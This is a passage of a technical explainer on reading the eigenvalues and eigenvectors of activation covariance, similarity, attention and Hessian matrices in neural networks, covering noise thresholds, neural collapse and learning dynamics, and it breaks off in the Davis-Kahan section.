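# How to read the leading eigenvectors of attention, similarity, covariance and Hessian matrices in neural networks

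## Four matrices and what their leading eigenvectors measure

Spectral analysis is the study of a neural network through the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of matrices computed from it. A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how each layer's activations are computed from the previous layer's. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. Nobody can inspect millions of activations and parameters one at a time, so researchers collect them into a matrix and look at the few directions in which that matrix is largest. The practice predates modern deep learning. In 1991, Elman applied principal component analysis to the hidden states of a simple recurrent network and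 followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount this work in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal workings.

The four matrices that come up most often are the covariance of activations, the matrix of similarities between inputs, the attention map and the Hessian of the loss. They are easy to confuse because each tends to have a few large eigenvalues, but their eigenvectors belong to different spaces, and a large eigenvalue means something different for each matrix.

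### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

Multiplying a vector by a square matrix M usually changes both its length and its direction. An eigenvector v satisfies Mv = λv, so M only stretches, shrinks or flips it, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor. A symmetric matrix M with p rows has p real eigenvalues, and p eigenvectors can always be chosen at right angles to one another. Its leading eigenvector is the unit-length vector v that maximizes vᵀMv. The sign of v is arbitrary because −v satisfies the same equation, so different software may swap the "positive" and "negative" ends of a direction.

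Attention maps are not symmetric, and a table of activations is usually not square, so singular vectors are used for these in place of eigenvectors. Singular vectors come in pairs that satisfy Yv = σu. The leading right singular vector v is the unit vector that Y stretches most, the left singular vector u is the direction of the result, and the singular value σ is the amount of stretch. Singular vectors and eigenvectors coincide for a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, but they can point in quite different directions for other square matrices. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, connect two of the four matrices by showing that the right singular vectors of Y are the eigenvectors of YᵀY and the left ones are the eigenvectors of YYᵀ. The two products share their non-zero eigenvalues, which are the squares of the singular values.

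### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds an attention output to this vector, then an MLP output. If h is the residual stream for all tokens and we ignore some rescaling steps, a layer computes h′ = h + Attn(h) and then h′ + MLP(h′). The residual stream at any depth is therefore the initial token embedding plus everything the earlier components have added.

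An attention module consists of several parallel heads, the parts that move information between tokens. For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens t and s is the dot product of t's query and s's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax turns token t's scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to token t's residual stream. The query and key weights affect the scores only through their product, the QK matrix, which determines how much weight each token gets. The product of the output and value weights, the OV matrix, determines what the head copies.

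The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) acts on each token separately. It multiplies by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues point out that single neurons have a special status inside the MLP because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. No such operation singles out coordinates in the residual stream, so a meaningful quantity may lie along any direction there.

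### The four definitions

In the table, x is the activation vector for one input, μ is the average of those vectors, L is the loss and θ is the list of parameters.

| Matrix | Formula | One row stands for | The leading vector lives in | A large value measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation covariance C | average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ | one activation coordinate | activation space | variance of activations along the vector |
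| Similarity matrix S | Sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀxⱼ, or a cosine or other kernel | one input or token | the list of inputs, one number each | a pattern of similarity shared by many inputs |
| Attention map A | row-wise softmax of the scores | one token receiving information | token positions | a heavily used route between tokens |
| Hessian H | Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ | one parameter | parameter space | sensitivity of the loss to a change of parameters |

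**Covariance.** The variance of the activations along a unit vector v is vᵀCv, where C is their covariance matrix. Maximising this over unit vectors requires Cv = λv, and the variance along any such v is λ. The leading eigenvector is therefore the direction of greatest variance, and dividing its eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives its share of the total variance. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are also called principal components.

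Jolliffe and Cadima interpret the principal components of nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and all nine of its weights have the same sign, so it measures overall size. The second accounts for 16.7%, and its weights for the three lengths have the opposite sign to those for the six heights and widths, so it measures an aspect of shape. A network's coordinates don't have names like "length" or "width", so the reader learns little from a component's weights alone and has to look at the inputs that score high and low on it.

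The same construction works when the vectors are functions. For a set of curves over time, the covariance matrix becomes a function C(s, t) of two moments, sums become integrals, and the eigenvectors become eigenfunctions a(t) that satisfy ∫C(s, t)a(t)dt = λa(s). The covariance operator is the map from a to that integral. It appears in neural network theory because a layer approaches a limit with infinitely many coordinates as its number of neurons grows. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) works in that limit and chooses the coordinates in which the operator is diagonal, with the largest values first. Its formula does not subtract the mean, so strictly the operator is a second-moment operator. An operator's name may not show whether the mean was subtracted, so it is worth checking the formula.

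**Similarity.** If the rows of X are the centred activation vectors for n inputs, then XᵀX is n times the covariance matrix, and XXᵀ is the similarity matrix of inner products between those vectors. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and each eigenvector of the similarity matrix gives the inputs' scores on the matching principal component, up to a scale factor. One can therefore compute whichever matrix is smaller. This correspondence does not hold if the similarities are cosines or the activations are not centred.

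The eigenvectors of similarity matrices are easier to compare across training runs than principal components are. Guth and colleagues found that wide image classifiers trained from different random starting points had nearly the same inner products between inputs, while their activations differed by a rotation. The eigenvectors can therefore be compared input by input, but the rotation prevents matching principal components coordinate by coordinate.

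**Attention.** An attention map describes one head on one input, whereas the QK and OV matrices depend only on the weights. The map's rows are receiving tokens and its columns are source tokens, so its singular vectors are easier to interpret than its eigenvectors. For example, if every row in a text of T tokens puts all its weight on the first token, the map has a single non-zero singular value, √T. The right singular vector is concentrated on the first token, the source, and the left one is spread evenly over all T receivers. An eigenvector can mislead because every row sums to one, which makes the all-ones vector a right eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 in any attention map, trained or random.

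**Hessian.** Moving the parameters a small distance ε along a unit eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by approximately ε·gᵀv + ½ε²λ, where g is the gradient. A direction with a large positive λ is called sharp because the loss curves upwards quickly along it, and one with λ near zero is called flat.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested how far from the current parameters a similar description holds, using a language model with 150 million parameters. They replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation at various points in training, continued training on the approximation, and recorded how long it predicted the true fall in loss to within 10%. At a batch size of 64, an approximation made a tenth of the way through training failed almost at once, while one made nine tenths of the way through held for a further 8.4% of the training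 budget. This suggests that curvature measured early in training describes only a very small neighbourhood of the current parameters. The test does not cover the whole Hessian, because the approximation uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, a part of the Hessian that can never have negative eigenvalues.

Negative eigenvalues also make "leading" ambiguous for Hessians, which can have them, unlike covariance matrices. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), Vardan Papyan found negative eigenvalues in the Hessians of image classifiers even after hundreds of passes through the training data. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports negative eigenvalues of very large magnitude in a language model with 120 billion parameters, but it used only ten steps of an approximate method and describes its plot as indicative. Anyone who reports the top Hessian eigenvectors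 should say whether "top" means most positive or largest in absolute value, because software packages may differ.

### Spectrum, bulk and outliers

The spectrum of a matrix is the full set of its eigenvalues, or of its singular values where those are the natural choice. Researchers usually draw it as a histogram. In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan (2020) "somewhat informally" defines the bulk as the eigenvalues that seem to follow a continuous distribution, and outliers as eigenvalues that each stand apart from the rest. A dominant direction is an eigenvector or singular vector whose corresponding value is much larger than most others of the same matrix.

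Sagun and colleagues gave an early description of such a spectrum for the Hessian in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016). They found a bulk close to zero, which depended on the architecture, and a few large positive eigenvalues, which depended on the data. Making the network bigger made the concentration around zero sharper but did not change the large eigenvalues. Papyan later described a more detailed structure for classifiers with C classes, and found it in activations, gradients and weights as well as in the Hessian. One eigenvalue lies far from the main bulk, C − 1 lie closer to it, and another C(C − 1) form either separate spikes or a small bulk of their own. With ten classes, these groups contain 1, 9 and 90 eigenvalues.

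Some spectra break less cleanly. In their language model, Meterez and colleagues often found a head whose size is set by the vocabulary, followed by a power-law tail. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, so the head contained far more than a few eigenvalues. A power-law tail also has no obvious edge, so the analyst should state any cut-off chosen within it.

### When eigenvalues are equal

If two eigenvectors v and w have the same eigenvalue λ, then M(av + bw) = λ(av + bw) for any numbers a and b, so every nonzero vector in the plane of v and w is also an eigenvector. The matrix therefore determines only the plane, and the two eigenvectors a program prints are an arbitrary choice from it.

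Measured eigenvalues are almost never exactly equal, even when the true ones are, so an eigenvector can look well defined when its direction is arbitrary. In *The curse of isotropy*, Szwagier and Pennec (2023) drew 25 datasets from a two-dimensional Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. Every dataset gave two distinct eigenvalues, but the directions of the eigenvectors varied widely across datasets. To decide when a gap is too small to trust, they use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, to compare a model in which two neighbouring eigenvalues are equal with one in which they differ. The result depends on the number of samples and the relative gap, which is the difference between the two eigenvalues divided by the larger. With 1,000 samples, BIC favours the equal model when the relative gap is below 21%. Other criteria gave thresholds of about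 10 to 20%. Putting larger sample sizes into their BIC formula gives thresholds of roughly 8% for 10,000 samples and 3% for 100,000.

These figures assume independent Gaussian samples. Neighbouring tokens in a text are far from independent, so 100,000 token activations are equivalent to fewer than 100,000 independent samples, and the safe gap is probably wider than the formula gives. Szwagier and Pennec found at least one pair below the threshold in all but one of the classical datasets they checked. The affected pairs included leading components, which are the ones people most like to interpret.

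Their remedy is to interpret the whole subspace. With 500 small patches cut from photographs of flowers, the individual leading components made little sense, but grouping them into a plane and a three-dimensional space showed families of coarse patterns in every orientation. One can also rotate the axes within the subspace to make them easier to interpret, as long as one remembers that the rotation is a choice.

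Nearly equal eigenvalues may be inherent to some of the spectra described above. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) traces Hessian outliers to a nearby, highly symmetric configuration in which many eigenvalues are exactly equal. For a mixture of k classes, an eigenvalue that occurs k − 1 times there splits into k − 1 separate outliers in the actual network. He analyzes three-layer networks in detail and only sketches the analysis for larger architectures. If the account is right, small departures from symmetry determine the individual eigenvectors within a group of such outliers, so it is safer to interpret the group as a whole.

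### Units and centring

If two activation coordinates each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, the covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). This matrix maps (1, 1) to (9, 9) and (1, −1) to itself, so its eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The leading eigenvector, (1, 1)/√2, weights both coordinates equally and accounts for 90% of the variance.

Dividing every value of the second coordinate by ten, as in a switch from millimetres to centimetres, reduces its variance by a factor of 100 and the covariance by a factor of ten, so the rows become (5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.05). The eigenvalues are now about 5.032 and 0.018, and the leading eigenvector is about (0.997, 0.080). Although only the units have changed, the leading eigenvector now points almost entirely along the first coordinate, and its share of the variance has risen to 99.6%.

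The usual fix is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix. Both versions of the example then give rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), with leading eigenvector (1, 1)/√2. Standardising is often sensible for data such as fossil teeth or household incomes. It is less obviously sensible for a residual stream, because it gives each coordinate equal weight and the coordinates there have no special status. Without standardising, however, the few coordinates that take extreme values in large language models can determine the first component by themselves. The Hessian's eigenvectors also depend on scale, and rescaling the parameters can change them even if the network computes exactly the same function.

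Centring matters just as much. Without subtracting the mean, the result is the second-moment matrix, which equals C + μμᵀ. If the original example has a mean of (3, −3), this matrix has rows (14, −5) and (−5, 14), with eigenvalue 19 for (1, −1)/√2 and 9 for (1, 1)/√2. The leading eigenvector is now the direction of the mean, which in this example is also the direction in which the data vary least. Papyan found this effect in real classifiers, where the global mean accounts for the single largest outlier and removing its contribution removes the outlier. Jolliffe and Cadima note that centred and uncentred analyses often share many eigenvectors, so the other components may be unaffected. Uncentred matrices are useful when, for instance, the mean itself is of interest, but it is a mistake to describe their first eigenvector as the main way in which inputs differ.

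### The order of work

The first step is to choose a matrix that fits the question, such as a similarity matrix to find which inputs produce similar responses, or the Hessian to find which weight changes would raise the loss. The next step is to compute the spectrum and leading eigenvectors, and to record the centring, the scaling and the number of samples.

The next step is to compare the spectrum with that of a null model, a random or untrained stand-in that shows what spectrum would appear without learning. A gap in the histogram is not enough, because pure noise can also produce isolated eigenvalues just beyond the edge of the bulk, as *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning* (2020) explains. If an eigenvalue stands out from the null model's spectrum and is far enough from its neighbours, one can try to label its eigenvector by examining the inputs, tokens or parameters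 that contribute most to it.

A label is only a hypothesis about what the direction does. Researchers can test it by removing the direction, or changing the activations along it, and measuring whether the network's behaviour changes as the label predicts. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it.

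## Why training makes a few directions large

A large eigenvalue can come from what the network learned to predict, from the statistics of its inputs, or from the design of the layer, so even an untrained layer can have one. If a layer multiplies inputs with covariance Σ by a random matrix W, the result has covariance WΣWᵀ, so a strongly dominant direction in the inputs usually reappears in the activations. The nonlinear function can add another. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which one eigenvalue of the output layer's Hessian was separated from the rest before training began. It came from ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so never gives a negative output. Training adds large directions in several other ways, each with its own assumptions.

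### Differences between class means

Suppose a classifier has C classes with equally many examples of each. Let μ be the average activation vector over all examples and μ_c the average over class c. The deviation of an activation vector x from μ has two parts:

x − μ = (x − μ_c) + (μ_c − μ).

Within each class, x − μ_c averages to zero, so the cross terms vanish in the average outer product. The covariance matrix is therefore exactly Σ_between + Σ_within, where Σ_between is the average of (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ and Σ_within is the average of (x − μ_c)(x − μ_c)ᵀ.

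The C deviations μ_c − μ add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the others, and they span at most C − 1 dimensions. With ten classes, Σ_between has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. The same bound holds for classes of unequal size if each class is weighted by its size, but the eigenvalues are then less likely to be similar.

Whether these directions have the largest eigenvalues depends on how widely the within-class variance is spread across dimensions. For example, ten classes might have a within-class variance of 1 in each of 512 dimensions, with class means that add a variance of 20 in each of nine dimensions. Within-class variation then makes up 74% of the total, yet the nine largest eigenvalues are 21 and all the others are 1. Class directions can therefore have the largest eigenvalues even when differences between classes account for a small share of the variance.

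The split is an identity that holds for raw pixels, random networks and any grouping of the inputs, so it can explain the number of outliers without showing that training produced them. Papyan supplied some of the missing evidence by subtracting each term from the measured matrix in turn and checking that the matching part of the histogram disappeared. He also found that the class means gradually separate from the bulk and become closer to orthogonal, layer by layer, which suggests that the network's own computation enlarges these directions. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (Fort and Ganguli, 2019) explains that class structure also appears in the Hessian because the gradients of any one class's score point in similar directions for different inputs.

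### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is the limiting case in which Σ_within shrinks to zero. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, using three types of architecture and seven datasets, and continued long after the training error had practically vanished. Four things happened together in the last layer before the output:

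- The activations of each class converged to their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the global mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles.
- The output weights for each class lined up with its class mean.
- The classifier came to choose whichever class had the nearest mean.

Vectors with equal lengths and equal angles of this kind form a simplex, like the lines from the centre of an equilateral triangle or regular tetrahedron to its corners. Σ_between then has C − 1 equal eigenvalues, so only the subspace spanned by their eigenvectors is well defined. A component that seems to contrast cats with dogs may therefore get its direction from small departures from the simplex.

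An average cosine close to −1/(K − 1) is commonly used as evidence that K vectors form a simplex, because any two vectors in a perfect simplex have exactly that cosine. This evidence is weak, as Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, because centring alone produces the same average. Centred vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum, which contains all the squared lengths and all the inner products, is also zero. If the lengths are equal, the average cosine must therefore be −1/(K − 1), whatever the arrangement. The informative measurement is how much the individual cosines vary. Papyan and colleagues showed separately that the angles became equal, so this objection does not undo their result.

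Their experiments used balanced classes and no data augmentation, and they measured collapse on the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse test performance, including when the features were transferred to another task. Tight clusters on training inputs are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned something general, and computing the class means and the spectrum on held-out inputs is safer.

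### Class structure in language models

Predicting the next token is also a classification task, with one class per token, but it breaks the conditions for neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four violations: the classes outnumber the dimensions, the classes are very unequal in size, similar contexts can have different continuations, and training usually stops long before the error reaches zero. They trained small models, with up to 205 million parameters, on synthetic children's stories. The text had 29,233 distinct tokens and the widest model had 1,024 dimensions, so a simplex was impossible and the C − 1 bound was too large to be useful.

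Within-class variability still fell as the models grew and trained for longer, and the drop correlated with lower validation loss. The class means spread more evenly over the sphere but did not line up with the output weights.

It is unclear how much of the fall reflects better separation. Wu and Papyan's measure divides the within-class variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means, so doubling every activation would reduce it by a factor of four without changing the geometry. Class means did get longer in their wider and longer-trained models. Abrahao found that the same kind of measure had produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of his work.

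Abrahao instead uses shares of the total variance, which do not depend on units. He took activations near the end of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, grouped them by the token that came next, and grouped the tokens into ten categories by clustering their means. Leaving aside one model with nearly collinear category means, he obtained this split:

| Source of variance | Share of total |
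|---|---|
| Different contexts before the same next token | 79–91% |
| Different tokens within a category | 4–13% |
| Different categories | 4–12% |

The shares showed no consistent trend with model size. These language models were therefore far from neural collapse, but the example with 512 dimensions shows that we cannot identify the directions with the largest eigenvalues from the shares alone.

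The category component comes partly from learning, since untrained models had about a tenth as much category structure. But clustering finds groups even in structureless data. The separation between clusters in the real activations was only 1.1 to 1.75 times that in Gaussian clouds with the same covariance. Abrahao notes that this comparison is strict, because the copied covariance already contains the effect of any real categories.

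The category share also changes over training. In the Pythia models, it rose sharply within the first 64 steps and peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand. It fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, then partly recovered in four of six model sizes. A leading direction from an early checkpoint may therefore have a different meaning, or be much less prominent, in the finished model.

Abrahao offers a theoretical reason why the remaining variation cannot disappear. Take a category with only two tokens. The model's preference between them depends on uᵀx, where u is the difference between their output weights and x is the activation vector. If the right choice depends on context, uᵀx has to vary with context, and so does x. He proves that the variance of x within the category is at least

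16q(1 − q)I / R²,

where q is the average probability of the first token, I is the information that context gives about the choice, and R is an upper limit on the length of u. If both tokens are equally common, the bound is 4I/R². The argument needs only a linear output layer, so it applies to transformers, but the proof covers only pairs of tokens. A direct test on 286 pairs from four models found the variance of uᵀx above its corresponding minimum every time, typically 21 times above it. The bound rules out complete collapse without predicting how much variance there will be.

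Category directions may also differ in size because of weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty applies to each token's output weights separately, so a large average weight vector adds more to it when the category has many distinct tokens. In a simplified model with two categories, the best average vectors have lengths inversely proportional to the number of distinct tokens, so a category of 100 tokens gets a vector ten times as long as a category of 1,000. The model treats activations as free variables and assumes that the choice of token within a category ignores context, an assumption Abrahao shows is false in trained models. The output weights still followed the predicted ordering in all 24 of his comparisons. Part of a direction's size may therefore reflect how the vocabulary divides into tokens and how training penalises weights.

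### The order of learning

Class means explain which directions can become large, but not when. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the timing for a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinear function, y = W₂W₁x. Its learning curves are far from straight, even though the network can only compute a linear map.

They assume whitened inputs, meaning inputs with equal variance in all directions and no correlations. The singular vectors of the correlation matrix between inputs and target outputs then divide the task into modes. Each mode pairs an input direction with an output direction, and its singular value s is the strength of the correlation. If a is the weight from the input direction into the hidden layer and b is the weight from there to the output direction, the network's strength on that mode is u = ab. With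 small, equal starting weights and modes that do not interfere with one another, u follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate, the factor that determines the size of each training step. Growth is slow at first because u itself is small, then nearly exponential, and it levels off as u approaches s. The solution from a starting value u₀ is

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀),

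and the time at which the mode is half learned is (τ/2s)·ln((s − u₀)/u₀).

Starting from u₀ = 0.01, a mode with s = 4 is half learned after ln(399)/8 ≈ 0.75 time constants, and one with s = 1 after ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.30. After 1.5 time constants, the strong mode has reached 3.99 and the weak one 0.17, a ratio of about 24, compared with 4 at the end of training. Each hidden-layer eigenvalue is proportional to u in this model, so the activation spectrum is also more uneven partway through training than at the end. An analyst who examines the spectrum at that point may mistake a slowly learned mode for an unimportant one.

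Simulations that started from small random weights stayed close to the formula, even though the modes interfere with each other in that case. A network with a smooth nonlinear activation function, trained on 32 inputs with a hierarchical pattern of output features, also stayed close to it. Saxe and colleagues caution that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

If the inputs are not whitened, the order of learning depends on their variance as well as on the task. Suppose two uncorrelated input directions have the same effect on the target, but one has nine times the variance of the other. Its covariance with the target is nine times as large, and under otherwise identical assumptions the network learns it nine times as fast. It also produces nine times as much variance in the hidden layer once both are fully learned. An autoencoder is the extreme case. It learns to reproduce its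 own input, so the target adds no information and the network learns the input's principal components in order of variance. A large activation component can therefore reflect an input feature that varies a lot and was easy to learn, even if other features matter just as much for the output.

### Spikes from a single gradient step

In nonlinear networks, one training step can create an outlier. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) study a network with one hidden layer, random starting weights and Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and neurons grow in proportion. They update only the first layer, using a squared-error loss.

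The network's output starts near zero, so its error on each example is almost equal to the label. Each neuron's gradient is then roughly the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, multiplied by that neuron's output weight. All the neurons therefore move along roughly the same input direction, by different amounts, so the columns of the weight update are nearly multiples of one vector and the update is approximately rank one. The new weights are the random initial weights plus this update, which appears as a spike in the spectrum if the step is large enough relative to the random weights.

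The main theorem on the spike gives its size and how well it aligns with the linear part of the target, which is the part that a weighted sum of the inputs can capture. The spike and the alignment appear only above a threshold. Alignment then improves with the size of the step, up to a limit set by the amount of data. Even in the favourable case of a purely linear target without noise and four examples per input dimension, the formula gives a squared cosine of at most 0.8 between the leading singular vector and the true direction. With as many neurons as input dimensions and a moderate learning rate (2 divided by the linear coefficient of the activation function), it gives 0.64.

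The target can also have no linear part. If the label is |x₁|, the absolute value of the first input coordinate, positive and negative inputs cancel, so the label-weighted average of the inputs has an expected value of zero. In a finite sample this average is not exactly zero, and the formula still gives a spike when the step is large enough, but the spike's direction comes from sampling noise. An outlier that was absent at the start is good evidence that training changed the weights, but it can have little to do with the rule behind the labels.

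The theorem shows that if the learning rate stays fixed as the network gets wider, fitting a linear output to the trained features works better than fitting one to the original random features, but cannot beat the best linear model on the raw inputs. Ba and colleagues prove that a much larger learning rate, growing with the square root of the number of neurons, can beat that linear model for some nonlinear targets. They conjecture that the leading eigenvector of the similarity matrix between hidden responses aligns with the labels, and their simulations support this.

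### Alignment between training and curvature

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats such steps many times, each on one or a few examples. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that in two simple problems, SGD moves into the few directions in which the Hessian has outlier eigenvalues.

In the first problem, the inputs come from k Gaussian clusters with linearly independent means, and a one-layer network learns to tell the clusters apart. After a number of steps proportional to the input dimension, the weights for each class lie almost entirely in the span of the top k eigenvectors of that class's block of the Hessian, and likewise for the second-moment matrix of the gradients. These weights and eigenvectors all lie close to the span of the cluster means, with an error that shrinks as the clusters tighten. If the means are orthogonal, the top eigenvector for each class points along that class's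 own mean.

The formula for the Hessian suggests that training does not create all of this structure. The block for one class is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where x is an input and p is the probability that the network gives to the class. This formula does not include the labels. When the weights are random and the inputs form tight clusters, p is close to 1/k everywhere, so the block is nearly a multiple of the inputs' second-moment matrix and its outliers come from clusters already in the data. The labels take effect through training, which moves the weights into the span of the corresponding eigenvectors and, when the means are orthogonal, separates one eigenvalue from the rest.

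The second problem needs a hidden layer. Its data form four clusters, centred at μ, −μ, ν and −ν. The clusters at ±μ share one label, and those at ±ν share the other. When training succeeds, the output layer's Hessian develops four outlier eigenvalues, one per cluster rather than one per class. SGD sometimes settles on a poor solution that distinguishes fewer clusters. The Hessian then has fewer outliers, but the weights still align with their eigenvectors, so alignment alone does not show that the network has learned the task well.

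These proofs need tight clusters and rely heavily on the symmetry of Gaussian noise. *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) extends the analysis to weaker signals. It finds a range of signal strengths, just below the level at which outliers exist from the start, where an outlier emerges only during SGD and its eigenvector correlates with a cluster mean. Neither analysis includes attention layers or text, so applying them to transformers is an extrapolation.

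### Weights and the network's sensitivity

The last mechanism connects large directions in the weights to what the trained network responds to. For a network with a single output f(x), the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the inputs, where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each input coordinate. With several outputs, the AGOP is the sum of this average over the outputs. The AGOP's leading eigenvector is the input direction to which the output is most sensitive on average. It can differ from the leading eigenvector of the input covariance, the direction in which the inputs vary most, because a network may ignore much of that variation.

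Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in *Science* in 2024 that, in trained networks, a layer's weight second-moment matrix, WᵀW, is approximately proportional to a power of the average gradient outer product (AGOP) taken with respect to that layer's input. If so, the leading right singular vectors of a weight matrix show which features of the layer's input most affect the network's output.

One can check this by hand in the linear network above. For one mode, the first layer's second moment is a² and the AGOP is a²b². Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so if the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and a² is exactly the square root of the AGOP. A mode that reaches ab = 4 then has a second moment of 4 and an AGOP of 16.

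The same calculation shows how the link can fail. If a mode starts with a² − b² = 15 and also reaches ab = 4, it ends with a = 4 and b = 1. Its AGOP is again 16, but its weight second moment is 16 instead of 4. The output is as sensitive to this mode's input direction as to the earlier one's, even though the weight second moment is four times as large. Weight decay gradually removes such imbalances, so the link should be more reliable in networks trained with weight decay for a long time.

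Testing the link between a network's weights and its average gradient outer product (AGOP) also risks circularity, because the AGOP itself contains the weights. If a network computes f(x) = g(Wx), the chain rule gives an AGOP of WᵀDW, where D is the average outer product of the gradients of g. If D is close to a multiple of the identity, the AGOP resembles WᵀW even for random weights. A high correlation between the two in a trained network is therefore informative only if it clearly exceeds the correlation in the same network before training.

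The AGOP contains no labels either. A network that has memorised random labels is still more sensitive to some input directions than to others, and its weights may reflect those directions. The link between the weights and the AGOP can support the claim that the network uses a direction, but it doesn't show whether that direction helps with the task on new inputs.

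## Telling learned directions in weight matrices from chance

A random matrix also has some singular values that are much larger than others, so the leading singular vectors of a weight matrix may have nothing to do with learning. Random matrix theory predicts how widely the singular values spread by chance alone, and how strong a learned direction must be to stand out from that spread. The main results are for covariance matrices, but with small changes they also apply to weight matrices.

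### The spectrum of pure noise

Suppose a layer's activations are pure noise, with p independent coordinates that each have variance σ². Every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is then σ². The eigenvalues computed from n samples differ by chance, and for large p and n they fill the range from

σ²(1 − √γ)² to σ²(1 + √γ)², where γ = p/n.

This is the Marchenko-Pastur law, which Baron (2026) derives in *Random matrix theory*, a set of lecture notes.

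With 768 coordinates, 3,072 samples and σ² = 1, γ is 0.25 and the range runs from 0.25 to 2.25. The first principal component therefore appears to have nine times as much variance as the last, even though the true variance is the same in every direction. With 100 samples per coordinate, the range is still 0.81 to 1.21.

### When a real direction becomes visible

Now let one direction v have a true variance λ greater than 1, while all the others keep a variance of 1. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché showed that such a direction produces an outlier only if λ is above a threshold, which for this model is 1 + √γ. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the formulas for what happens above it. The largest observed eigenvalue approaches

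λ(1 + γ/(λ − 1)),

and the squared overlap (the squared cosine) between the estimated eigenvector and v approaches

(1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1)).

In the example with γ = 0.25, the threshold is 1.5 and the formulas give these values:

| True eigenvalue | Largest observed eigenvalue | Squared overlap with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.25 (the noise edge) | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
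| 4 | 4.33 | 0.90 |

A true eigenvalue of 2 thus produces a visible outlier, but the observed eigenvalue is a quarter too large, and the estimated eigenvector is about 39° away from the true one. *On the principal components of sample covariance matrices* (2014) describes the estimate as lying on a cone around the true direction. A fresh sample would give another vector on the same cone, with an error almost unrelated to the first. We can therefore check the accuracy of the estimate by computing the eigenvector from two independent samples of equal size. The cosine between the two estimates is roughly the squared cosine between each estimate and the true eigenvector.

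A true eigenvalue of 1.4 produces no visible outlier, and a more sophisticated method may not help. *Sparse PCA* (2024) notes that below the threshold, no method can reliably detect v or estimate it better than chance if v is equally likely to point in any direction. Prior knowledge about v can help, and *Estimating the principal components of correlation matrices from all their empirical eigenvectors* (2015) combines weak information about v from many sample eigenvectors with the knowledge that v has some large entries. Without such knowledge, the solution is more data. An eigenvalue of 1.4 crosses the threshold at 4,800 samples. For an eigenvalue of 2, about 14,600 samples would raise the squared overlap to 0.9.

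These thresholds assume noise of equal variance in every direction. If the noise is structured, the largest eigenvalue may come from the noise even though the signal is visible in a lower component. *Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices* (2026) analyses a case in which the matrix entries depend on distances between random points. There, a weak signal appears in a lower component, so anyone who keeps only the first component misses it. As the signal grows stronger, its eigenvalue overtakes the leading one, and the first component's overlap with the signal jumps from zero to a positive value.

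### Why close eigenvalues make eigenvectors unstable

An eigenvalue can clear the noise edge and still have an unreliable eigenvector if another eigenvalue lies nearby. The Davis-Kahan theorem puts a limit on the damage. Let M be the true symmetric matrix, E the error in our estimate of it, and δ the distance from an eigenvalue of M to its nearest neighbour. In one common form of the theorem, the angle θ between the true and estimated eigenvectors satisfies

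sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/δ,

where ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E.

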